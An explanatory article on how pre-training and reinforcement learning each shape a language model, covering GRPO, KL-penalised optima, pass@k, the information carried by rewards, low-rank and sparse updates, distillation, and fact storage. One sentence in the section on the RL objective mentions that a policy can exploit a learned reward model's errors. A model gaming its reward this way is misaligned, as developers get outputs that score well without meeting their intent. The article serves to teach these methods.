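# What pre-training and reinforcement learning each contribute to a language model

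## Two ways of training one model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Its developers train it in two ways. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text that people have written. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model generates text, some procedure scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring text more likely. Both kinds of training adjust the same parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the network's output, so nobody can divide a finished model into a part that came from pre-training and a part that came from RL.

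A common view is that pre-training gives a model knowledge and RL gives it strategy. This is intuitive because people have written facts down in encyclopaedias, but hardly anyone has written down the best next move in an unfamiliar situation. Whether the view is correct depends on what the two kinds of training compute.

### Tokens and the order of the stages

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine draws one. The program then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

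Liu and colleagues released their model after each major stage of training, so it is a convenient example of the usual order. They first pre-trained it on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Mid-training continued next-token prediction on about 100 billion more tokens, selected for science and reasoning. They then extended the length of text the model can take in at once from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000. Next came supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is next-token training on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. This was followed by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and then by RL on instruction following. The last step was distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others.

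Other developers arrange the later stages differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses SFT on 9 million samples, followed by seven separate rounds of RL that begin with reasoning and coding and end with human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the typical size of mid-training as 100 to 500 billion tokens and describes its purpose as preparing the model for RL.

Strictly, a "base model" is one that has been through pre-training and no later stage. Liu and colleagues use the term for a checkpoint that has also been through mid-training. A comparison between a "base" model and its RL-trained successor can therefore start from a model already trained on a large amount of selected reasoning text.

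### Predicting text that someone else wrote

The pre-training objective is to minimise the negative log-probability of each token that actually occurs in the text:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position t, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 at that position. A probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over the Instella vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8 on every token. Training computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it.

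Pre-training is observational learning, because other people produced the data and the model's outputs during training don't change what data it receives next. The objective also doesn't measure the quality of the text. If the author of a web page made an arithmetic error, predicting that error lowers the loss.

SFT uses nearly the same formula, but the sum runs only over the tokens of the response, given the prompt (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). In *Rufus-Air*, for example, the loss covers only the assistant's steps, not the user's messages or the output of tools. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, classes SFT as behaviour cloning, which means learning to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions. A known weakness of behaviour cloning is that one mistake tends to lead to more.

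### Training on the model's own attempts

Applying RL to a language model requires describing the model as something that acts. Yang and colleagues define the situation as the prompt plus whatever the model has generated so far, and the action as the next token. Appending that token produces the new situation. The policy, the rule that gives each action its probability in each situation, is the language model itself. Reward typically arrives only at the end, when a verifier such as a test suite or an answer key checks whether the attempt succeeded, or when a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences, scores it.

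A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort all the later stages of training by where the rollouts come from. In on-policy learning the current model generates them, while in off-policy learning they come from another source, such as a human expert, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues point out that outside examples can show a model behaviour it would not yet produce reliably, whereas training on its own attempts covers the situations it actually reaches, including those its own errors lead to.

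The usual RL objective has two terms:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward r for an output y to a prompt x. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the model as it stood after SFT. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, a policy that maximises a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Scoring outputs against an answer key leaves fewer errors to exploit, and some developers drop the penalty when they have one.

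Maximising this is harder than minimising a prediction loss because a test suite has no slope. It passes or fails a program without showing which parameter changes would have helped. Policy-gradient methods get around this by having the model make several attempts, which the verifier scores. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in good attempts and lowers it in bad ones, in proportion to the score. As in pre-training, the update acts on the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. A policy-gradient step therefore amounts to next-token training, except that the model wrote the text and each attempt is weighted by how well it went, with negative weights allowed.

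A reward of 1 means little on a prompt where every attempt earns 1. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each attempt with others at the same prompt. The model generates a group of attempts, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the attempt's advantage, and it applies equally to every token in the attempt. If 8 attempts out of 64 are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If only 1 in 64 is correct, its advantage is about +7.9. If all 64 fail or all succeed, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) defines every advantage as zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

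The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimisation, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, that estimates how well an attempt is likely to turn out. GRPO does without that network, which saves considerable memory and computation. It keeps the older method's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update. In the original experiments, the researchers used 64 attempts per question, a reward model for scoring and a penalty weight of 0.04. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition problems of MATH.

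### The optimum of the penalised objective

For the penalised objective one can write down the best possible policy exactly. Take the reference model's probability for each output, multiply by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the sum come out right. The proof, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) presents it, takes a few lines. Some algebra turns the objective, for any policy one cares to propose, into β log Z minus β times that policy's divergence from π*. The first part does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy is π* itself. The same exponential form is an old acquaintance in statistical physics and control theory, and according to *Exponential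 families from a single KL identity* (2026) researchers on language models largely rediscovered it for themselves.

Suppose a reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.90 and two correct answers with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. Reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With β at 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), about 54.6, for a correct answer and exp(0), which is 1, for the wrong one. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.90, 4.91 and 0.55. Dividing each product by their sum, 6.36, gives the middle column of the results below. The other two columns repeat the calculation for a heavier and a lighter penalty, and the last row adds a correct answer to which the reference model assigns zero probability.

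| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 | Optimum, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.14 | below 0.01 |
| Correct, common | 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Correct, rare | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Correct, absent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.25, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.10 to 0.86. It doesn't reach 1 because, past that point, the penalty for drift grows faster than the reward. A policy that gave only correct answers, in their original proportions, would score 0.42 on the penalised objective, while the optimum scores 0.46. The two correct answers keep their ratio of nine to one at every value of β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the general result that outputs with equal reward keep their reference proportions. The objective therefore doesn't favour the rarer solution, even if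 it is more elegant.

The last row matters most for what RL can contribute. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise it, because zero times any multiplier is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of RL as tilting the reference policy towards reward, and notes that as β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the best answers that the reference supports.

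In practice, a language model gives almost no output a probability of exactly zero, so the more relevant case is a very small probability. If the only correct answer starts at one in a million, the optimum raises it to about one in 18,000 with β at 0.25, and almost to certainty with β at 0.04. But the formula covers every possible output, while training uses only the outputs the model samples, and 64 attempts will almost never include a one-in-a-million answer. Training won't reach the optimum if none of the attempts leads towards it.

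There are other reasons real training may not reach this optimum. One is that GRPO settles at a different point. Vojnovic and Yun attribute the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its way of estimating the drift penalty; changing both restores the exponential form. For the question above, with β at 0.25 and very large groups, GRPO settles with a probability of about 0.95 on correct answers, instead of 0.86. It still raises the probability of correct answers, and any answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

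The reference may also change during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, because the accumulated penalty otherwise stalls learning after a few hundred steps. Each replacement lets the tilt compound, so a second full round on the same question would cut the probability of the wrong answer from 0.14 to about 0.003.

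Some recipes have no β. According to *One-Way Policy Optimization for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, removes the penalty to avoid holding the model back too much. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers earns the same expected reward, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on expected reward alone tends to drive the model towards a single outcome. Removing the penalty can do worse damage. In the controlled experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when reward was sparse, and its error grew as training went on. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty tied them to their own recent attempts, so the result is weak evidence about large pre-trained models.

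Finally, the derivation treats every prompt separately, as if training could set the probabilities for one question without affecting any other. A network uses the same parameters for all questions, so practice on easy problems may raise the probability of a good answer to a hard one that no attempt has yet solved. The formula for a single prompt cannot represent this effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards converges to a success rate above the reference model's. It also proves that actual training stays near that rate as long as the errors of sampling, optimisation and approximation remain small, which has to be checked empirically for each run.

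### Counting successes with pass@k

If RL mostly shifts probability among answers, it can raise accuracy by making an old ability more reliable, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to distinguish this from a new ability. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@64 of about 47% and a pass@256 of about 92%.

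For the three-answer question, tilting with β = 0.25 raises pass@1 from 0.10 to 0.86. But pass@64 was already above 0.998 before any RL, so tilting barely improves it. In the 1% example, pass@64 is also the chance that a GRPO group of 64 contains at least one success, so about 53% of groups would contain only failures and provide no signal from the reward.

A strong penalty can also hurt performance on this measure. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters, and compared them with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the heaviest penalty kept the solutions highly varied and reached a pass@8 of 0.825, slightly better than rehearsal's 0.797. On MathIR, the same penalty reached only 0.207, compared with 0.816 for rehearsal. The untrained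 model's solutions on PantryPlan were already varied, which suggests that anchoring a model to its reference helps when the reference model's solutions are varied to begin with.

### Knowledge and strategy

Knowledge here means information about what is true or typical, such as the fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. A sample of text can convey it directly. Strategy means choosing what to do next in order to reach a goal, such as deciding halfway through a proof to abandon induction and look for a counterexample.

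Many cases are less clear-cut. In chess, the name of the Ruy Lopez opening and how often grandmasters play it are facts, while whether to play it today against an opponent who needs only a draw is a choice. But opening books also record choices, since strong players worked out good replies over many years and published them. A model that has only learned to predict game records will therefore play sound moves, using strategy it learned from text, until the game leaves the book and there are no recorded moves to follow.

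Long addition is mixed in another way. School textbooks teach the procedure. To add 478 and 356, you write 4 and carry 1, write 3 and carry 1, then write 8. The rule itself is knowledge, but carrying it out takes a chain of actions, each of which depends on the last. A model can state the rule correctly and still lose a carry when adding twenty-digit numbers. The rule also leaves open whether to set out the columns or give the total straight away. If a model has learned both habits, rewarding correct totals can encourage the slower one, and so can training on text in which people show their working.

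A skill therefore combines knowledge and strategy. Knowledge is the part that can be found in existing text, and strategy is the part that depends on the goal and the situation. The boundary between them shifts as the corpus changes, because once a solution is published, people can look up what they previously had to work out.

With that proviso, evidence can count against the claim that pre-training supplies most of what a model knows and RL supplies most of its ability to choose what to do next. The first half of the claim is close to the standard description; Yang and colleagues credit pre-training with "broad world knowledge". Sources disagree about the second half. Boels quotes Sergey Levine, a researcher in robot learning, as saying that "Data without optimization won't allow us to solve new problems in new ways", which implies that new solutions come from optimisation. Verma (2026),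 in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about RL runs on one or a few graphics processors, says that RL against a program teaches judgment, but titles one chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

Levine's version and Verma's chapter title lead to different predictions. If RL creates strategies, a trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve in any feasible number of attempts. If RL only selects strategies the base model already has, the base model's pass@k should reach the trained model's as k grows. The whole hypothesis would be doubtful if demonstrations alone produced equally good choices in situations the demonstrators never met, or if reward taught facts efficiently.

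## How much information each training signal carries

Whether reward could teach facts efficiently depends partly on how much information it carries. Information theory measures, in bits, how far a message narrows down the possibilities. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, and ten bits pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities.

In pre-training the message is the token that actually came next. If the model had given that token probability p, seeing it supplies −log₂(p) bits, which is the pre-training loss in different units. In RL the message is the reward. Suppose the verifier only passes or fails an attempt, and the model succeeds with probability p. A pass then carries −log₂(p) bits and a fail −log₂(1 − p), so an attempt yields on average

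$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is the binary entropy of the success rate. It peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1, because a result that is certain in advance provides no information.

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from one pass/fail attempt | Chance that 64 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | almost 100% |
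| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 6% |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.0015 | 0.6% |

At 0.5 the two signals are level. At 0.001 the answer is worth nearly 900 times as much as an attempt.

Seeing the correct answer can't provide less information on average than the reward, since anyone who knows the answer can work out the reward. The formulas seem to show the opposite above 0.5. At 0.9, they give 0.15 bits for the answer and 0.47 for the reward. This happens because −log₂(p) covers only the cases where the favoured answer is correct, while the entropy averages over every outcome. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. On average, seeing the correct answer provides 0.80 bits, and testing the favoured answer provides 0.47. With only two possible answers, the averages would be equal because a failed guess would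 identify the other one, but the reward provides less information when a failure leaves many alternatives.

### One name among 10,000

Suppose a model has to learn who founded a village school, and it assigns equal probability to 10,000 names. A sentence that names the founder supplies log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, bits of information. The network may need to train on the sentence several times before it can reproduce the name, even though the sentence contains all the information needed.

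If the model is instead trained without the sentence and rewarded for correct guesses, the first guess yields 0.0015 bits on average. A guesser who ruled out each failed name would need about 5,000 attempts on average. GRPO takes longer because the model learns nothing from a group of 64 failures. It keeps sampling from all 10,000 names, so its first success comes after 10,000 attempts on average, or about 157 groups.

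A finer-grained reward would greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If the score showed whether the right name came earlier or later in the alphabet, a guesser could halve the list each time and finish within 14 attempts. But whoever writes that scoring program must already know the answer, and could have stated it in a sentence instead.

Reward carries much more information per attempt when a model is searching for a proof or a program repair. Many different attempts would pass, a checker can often recognise one without a reference solution, and a pre-trained model may succeed several times in a hundred from the start.

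### A millionth as much per unit of compute

Attempts also take more computation than sentences, which widens the gap. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimated that RL on the longest current tasks offers a model roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training. He counts bits per token, using the computation needed to produce and learn from one token as the common unit.

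In pre-training, a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens limits the information per token to about 16 bits. The limit drops to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and Ord puts it at about 3 bits for most of training, since context makes the next token fairly predictable. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens, which leaves room for 3 bits per token. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article on training with small updates by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines, weakens this check. It cites experiments in which networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate GPT-4 would have room for only 0.2 bits per token. This is a fifteenth of Ord's figure, but the difference matters little to a ratio of a million.

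For RL, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A later version wrote about 23,000. One pass/fail result per 10,000 tokens or more comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, he uses tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, counting input and output, and Ord guesses that a million output tokens would be typical. That gives one bit per million tokens, compared with about 3 bits per token in pre-training, a ratio he rounds to a millionth. He expects the ratio to fall further as developers train on longer tasks.

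The estimate assumes a single pass/fail result at the end of each attempt and a success rate near 50%. Ord stresses that he is comparing upper limits, so a model may learn much less than the signal carries in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit for RL, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

The assumption about success rates favors RL. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attempt yields 0.011 bits, so the gap widens by another factor of almost 90. A model that has to improve from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 10,000, and then to one in 1,000, gets almost no information from reward for most of that process. If each tenfold improvement took the same amount of computation, RL would be informative only during a short final stretch. That premise is doubtful, because the scaling laws behind it (empirical rules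 relating computation to a model's performance) describe prediction loss, or sometimes error rates, and getting from 90% to 99% reliability may take as much computation as reaching 90%.

The practical conclusion holds despite the objection. While successes are very rare, something other than reward has to make them more common. Pre-training does most of this, and mid-training on worked solutions or a course of easier problems can help further. In self-play games, the opponent is a copy of the player and so always about equally strong, which keeps the success rate near 50% without anyone having to adjust the difficulty.

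### Fast learning from few bits

RL often improves language models faster than this reckoning suggests. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some speakers always lie and the others never do. Each training step used 24 puzzles with 8 attempts at each, so pass/fail scoring supplied at most 192 bits per step. With a rounding method they propose, accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 0.12 to 0.51 by step 9 and to 0.79 by step 19. The rewards up to that point came to less than 4,000 bits, about as much as 500 characters of plain text. In a separate test on 64 puzzles, a single step took a model with no rounding from 0.17 to 0.84. That jump deserves some caution because it comes from one preprint and is hard to reconcile with the slower gains in the longer run, but even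 those gains are puzzling given so few bits.

One answer, still largely a conjecture, is that nearly all of RL's few bits concern the goal, while most pre-training bits concern something else. A file of random tokens from Instella's vocabulary would supply 17 bits per token indefinitely, more than any book, but no model could learn anything useful from it. In ordinary text, the prediction loss counts both tokens that matter to the goal and tokens that don't. In a worked solution to a school problem, for example, some tokens give the method, while others reflect incidental choices, such as writing "so" instead of "therefore" or naming the child Anna.

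In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument, which they call signal separation. Demonstrations don't indicate which of their features matter, so SFT trains the model to reproduce the wording along with the method. In RL, features unrelated to success appear equally often in good and bad attempts, so their effects cancel over many samples.

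In the earlier GRPO group, 8 attempts were correct (advantage about +2.65 each) and 56 were wrong (about −0.38 each). If half of each contain the word "therefore", the push towards that word from the correct attempts (4 × 2.65) and the push away from it from the wrong ones (28 × 0.38) cancel, apart from rounding. If 6 of the correct attempts but only 14 of the wrong ones check their arithmetic, the net push towards checking is about +10.6. With real samples the cancellation is only approximate, so some noise remains, and training also rewards habits that merely happen to accompany success.

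A few thousand bits can select one behaviour from an astronomical number of alternatives, but only if the model can already produce those alternatives. The same bits couldn't specify English grammar. An untrained network would fail the knights-and-knaves puzzles every time, so its rewards would have zero entropy. The reply therefore explains why a little reward can have a large effect after pre-training, but it assumes that pre-training has supplied the behaviours to select from.

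Bits measure how much uncertainty a message removes, regardless of whether that uncertainty mattered. A random ten-digit telephone number carries 33 bits, while the answer to whether a bridge will hold carries at most one on average. Ord concedes that success at a task is nearly always relevant to it, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He attributes RL's success to the depth of ability it builds in a narrow area. DeepMind's early RL agents played some Atari games far better than people, but training on one game usually impeded learning another. Pre-training, by contrast, covered fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics whether or not the developers cared about them. Ord therefore expects RL to produce fewer abilities that surprise developers. He offers no measurements to support this hypothesis, but it shows why bits that are irrelevant to one task can be useful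 for another, such as answering a later question about the Ming dynasty.

### How small an update can be

If RL absorbs so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold what it learned. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this testable. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices W and adds a trainable correction:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, and A and B are thin matrices whose width is the rank of the correction. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction adjusts 8,000.

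Thinking Machines used LoRA to train the base version of Llama-3.1-8B by RL on mathematics problems. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiments. On a larger and harder set of problems with a different model, low-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning again progressed almost identically, and both models began to write longer solutions, check their work and backtrack. In supervised training on large datasets, low-rank LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning after a number of steps that depended on the rank, as one would expect if it had run out of capacity.

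The authors had predicted the RL result from a bound on what reward can convey. A policy-gradient update for one attempt is a product, G = S × A. S is the direction in parameter space that makes the attempt more likely, and A (here a number, no longer a matrix) is the advantage. The attempt and the current parameters fix S completely, whatever the score turns out to be. Anything the update reveals about the unknown reward function R must therefore enter through A:

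$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

The left side is the information that the update carries about the reward function, given the training so far. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, the right side is at most log₂(B) bits, regardless of model size or attempt length. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 correction had about 3 million parameters to store them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained with RL directly from the base model, used about 5.3 million attempts, and the article predicts that LoRA could reproduce that run as well.

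The bound covers only policy-gradient methods. An agent that runs a program may get back an error message containing hundreds of bits, but a policy-gradient update doesn't train the model to predict that message. An algorithm that did, and that built up a model of its environment, might learn much more from each attempt.

Three million parameters is also a roomy container for 320,000 bits, so the match with full fine-tuning is a lenient test. Morris and colleagues made it far more severe. They broke each weight matrix down into its strongest directions, U, Σ and V, and allowed training to recombine these only through a short list of numbers v:

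$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices P are random and fixed. If every layer shares the same v, the whole network can have as few as one trained parameter.

Training 13 parameters with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same number with SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, enough to reconstruct the trained model from the original model and the fixed random matrices.

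The 15-point gain depends on the starting figure, though. Elsewhere the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a number from another group's evaluation, which is less than 4 points below the 91.8% listed beside it. On average across six mathematics benchmarks that include harder problems, the model scored 40.3% untrained, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning of all 7.6 billion. The gain with 13 parameters was thus about two thirds of the gain with full fine-tuning. The untrained and full fine-tuning scores here also come from the other group, so differences in testing may account for some of the gain.

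Twenty-six bytes seem too few to hold a new method of solving equations, but they could hold a change of style. Morris and colleagues suggest that this was all the model needed, for instance a shift towards longer solutions, because it already had the knowledge. Their other results fit this reading. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models of similar performance and barely improved with fewer than five, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data had included similar problems. Thinking Machines had chosen Llama for its main RL experiments because of this concern about Qwen. All the models Morris and colleagues tested had already been through instruction training, and the tests covered only mathematics, so the results are little evidence of what RL would have to add to a true base model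 or in other subjects.

The gap between RL and SFT also doesn't settle the question of signal separation. The SFT runs imitated solutions from elsewhere, while the RL runs learned from the model's own, so part of SFT's disadvantage may come from having to learn an unfamiliar way of writing. The authors acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

### Counting changed weights

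Other work leaves training unrestricted and counts how many weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and found between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The researchers then repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched the originals almost exactly and did at least as well on the tests.

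The number of weights that changed doesn't measure how much information the reward carries. In one 7-billion-parameter model, about 31.5% of the weights changed, and recording which ones could take some 6 billion bits. This doesn't contradict the small bound on the information in reward, because most of the pattern comes from S, the part of the update that depends on the model and its sampled attempts and would be the same whatever the reward function. The changes were also nearly full-rank, so they weren't simple in the way that a low-rank LoRA correction is.

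Much of the apparent lack of change in a model's weights during RL is due to rounding. Developers usually keep a precise 32-bit copy of each weight for training and a coarser copy, in a 16-bit format called bf16, for generating text. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.000001, a typical size in RL, changes the precise copy but is lost when the weight is rounded to bf16. The coarse copy changes only after about 60 such updates in the same direction. Gao and Gao found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the coarse weights changed at each step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that over 99.4% were unchanged at each step in another model, while small updates kept accumulating in the precise copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), which tracked a 30-billion-parameter model under five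 RL set-ups, also attributes the lack of change to the conversion between formats.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, tested this by raising the learning rate so that more updates would clear the rounding threshold, and most of the sparsity disappeared. With a measure suited to bf16, they still found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. They also found that rounding can't fully explain the pattern, because five RL runs from one starting model, on different data and with different algorithms, tended to change the same weights. The overlap between two runs in the layer they examined was about 0.58, while chance would have given about 0.43. The pre-trained model evidently influences which weights RL changes.

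Mukherjee and colleagues attribute RL's small weight changes to the training data. SFT also changed few of the weights when it used the model's own successful attempts, as did preference training when it followed SFT on the same data. Training on text that the model already assigns high probability requires only small adjustments. The source of the text therefore seems to explain the small updates at least as much as how little information the reward carries.

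### A dense signal on the model's own attempts

On-policy distillation gives a model a signal at every token, as SFT does, but on the model's own attempts, as in RL. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a smaller student model generates an attempt and a stronger teacher model supervises each token, given what the student has written so far.

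The usual measure at each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. Averaged over the student's own outputs, this is the same KL divergence as in the earlier penalty term, with the teacher replacing the reference model. Suppose a student writes a 2,000-token solution and gets a sign wrong at token 300. GRPO gives all 2,000 tokens the same negative advantage. If the student gave the wrong sign a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, distillation gives that token a penalty of log₂(0.6/0.01), or 5.9 bits, and gives almost no penalty to tokens on which the two models agree.

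Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* presents the method as a remedy for RL's sparse feedback, which teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt regardless of the attempt's length. The reported savings vary. According to McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, a student reached 70% on the 2024 AIME with 1,800 hours of GPU time, compared with 17,920 for RL. A researcher's notes, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), put the company's claimed gain at 50 to 100 times. The comparison overstates distillation's advantage unless it includes the compute used for the teacher, which must already be good at the task and may have learned it through RL.

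The extra bits describe the teacher's probabilities, so they are less useful to the student where those probabilities are a poor guide to success. The same notes discuss a follow-up study, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, which found the token-by-token signal brittle on long tasks. One plausible reason is that a student's mistakes can lead it into situations the teacher would rarely have reached, where the teacher's probabilities are less informative.

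A pass/fail reward needs no teacher, so it can reinforce a solution that no available model would have recommended, provided the learner finds it. For cases where problems with checkable answers are scarce, *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends, based on its experiments, using sparse reward on models that can explore and find better behaviour, then using a dense teacher signal to compress that behaviour into a smaller model.

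## Why facts are learned from text rather than from reward

Text carries more bits than reward, and its writers only need to get a fact right to teach it. A beginner who writes that bishops move diagonally is as good a source on that point as a grandmaster, even though the beginner's games are a poor guide to where to move a bishop. Developers can therefore gather factual text from almost anybody.

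Some writers are wrong, but they often make different mistakes. Suppose that of 100 web pages naming the capital of Australia, 80 give Canberra, 15 Sydney and 5 Melbourne. A model that matched these proportions would answer "Canberra" 80% of the time, and always taking its most probable answer would give "Canberra" every time. This fails when a mistake is more common than the truth, because the mistake is then the more probable answer.

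### How a network stores a fact

A model can memorize a sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained a small language model from scratch on their biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, and the facts always in the same order, the model memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

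To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. When the network had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. The network had tied the employer to all the preceding details, roughly like "born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name lacks those details. When the network had been trained on varied biographies, the classifier was nearly always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

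Fine-tuning couldn't repair the poorly stored facts, even in a larger model after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Mixing the questions into pre-training worked much better, giving 86.6% accuracy with only one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test RL, but RL would probably have the same problem, since reward can only reinforce a correct answer that the model sometimes gives.

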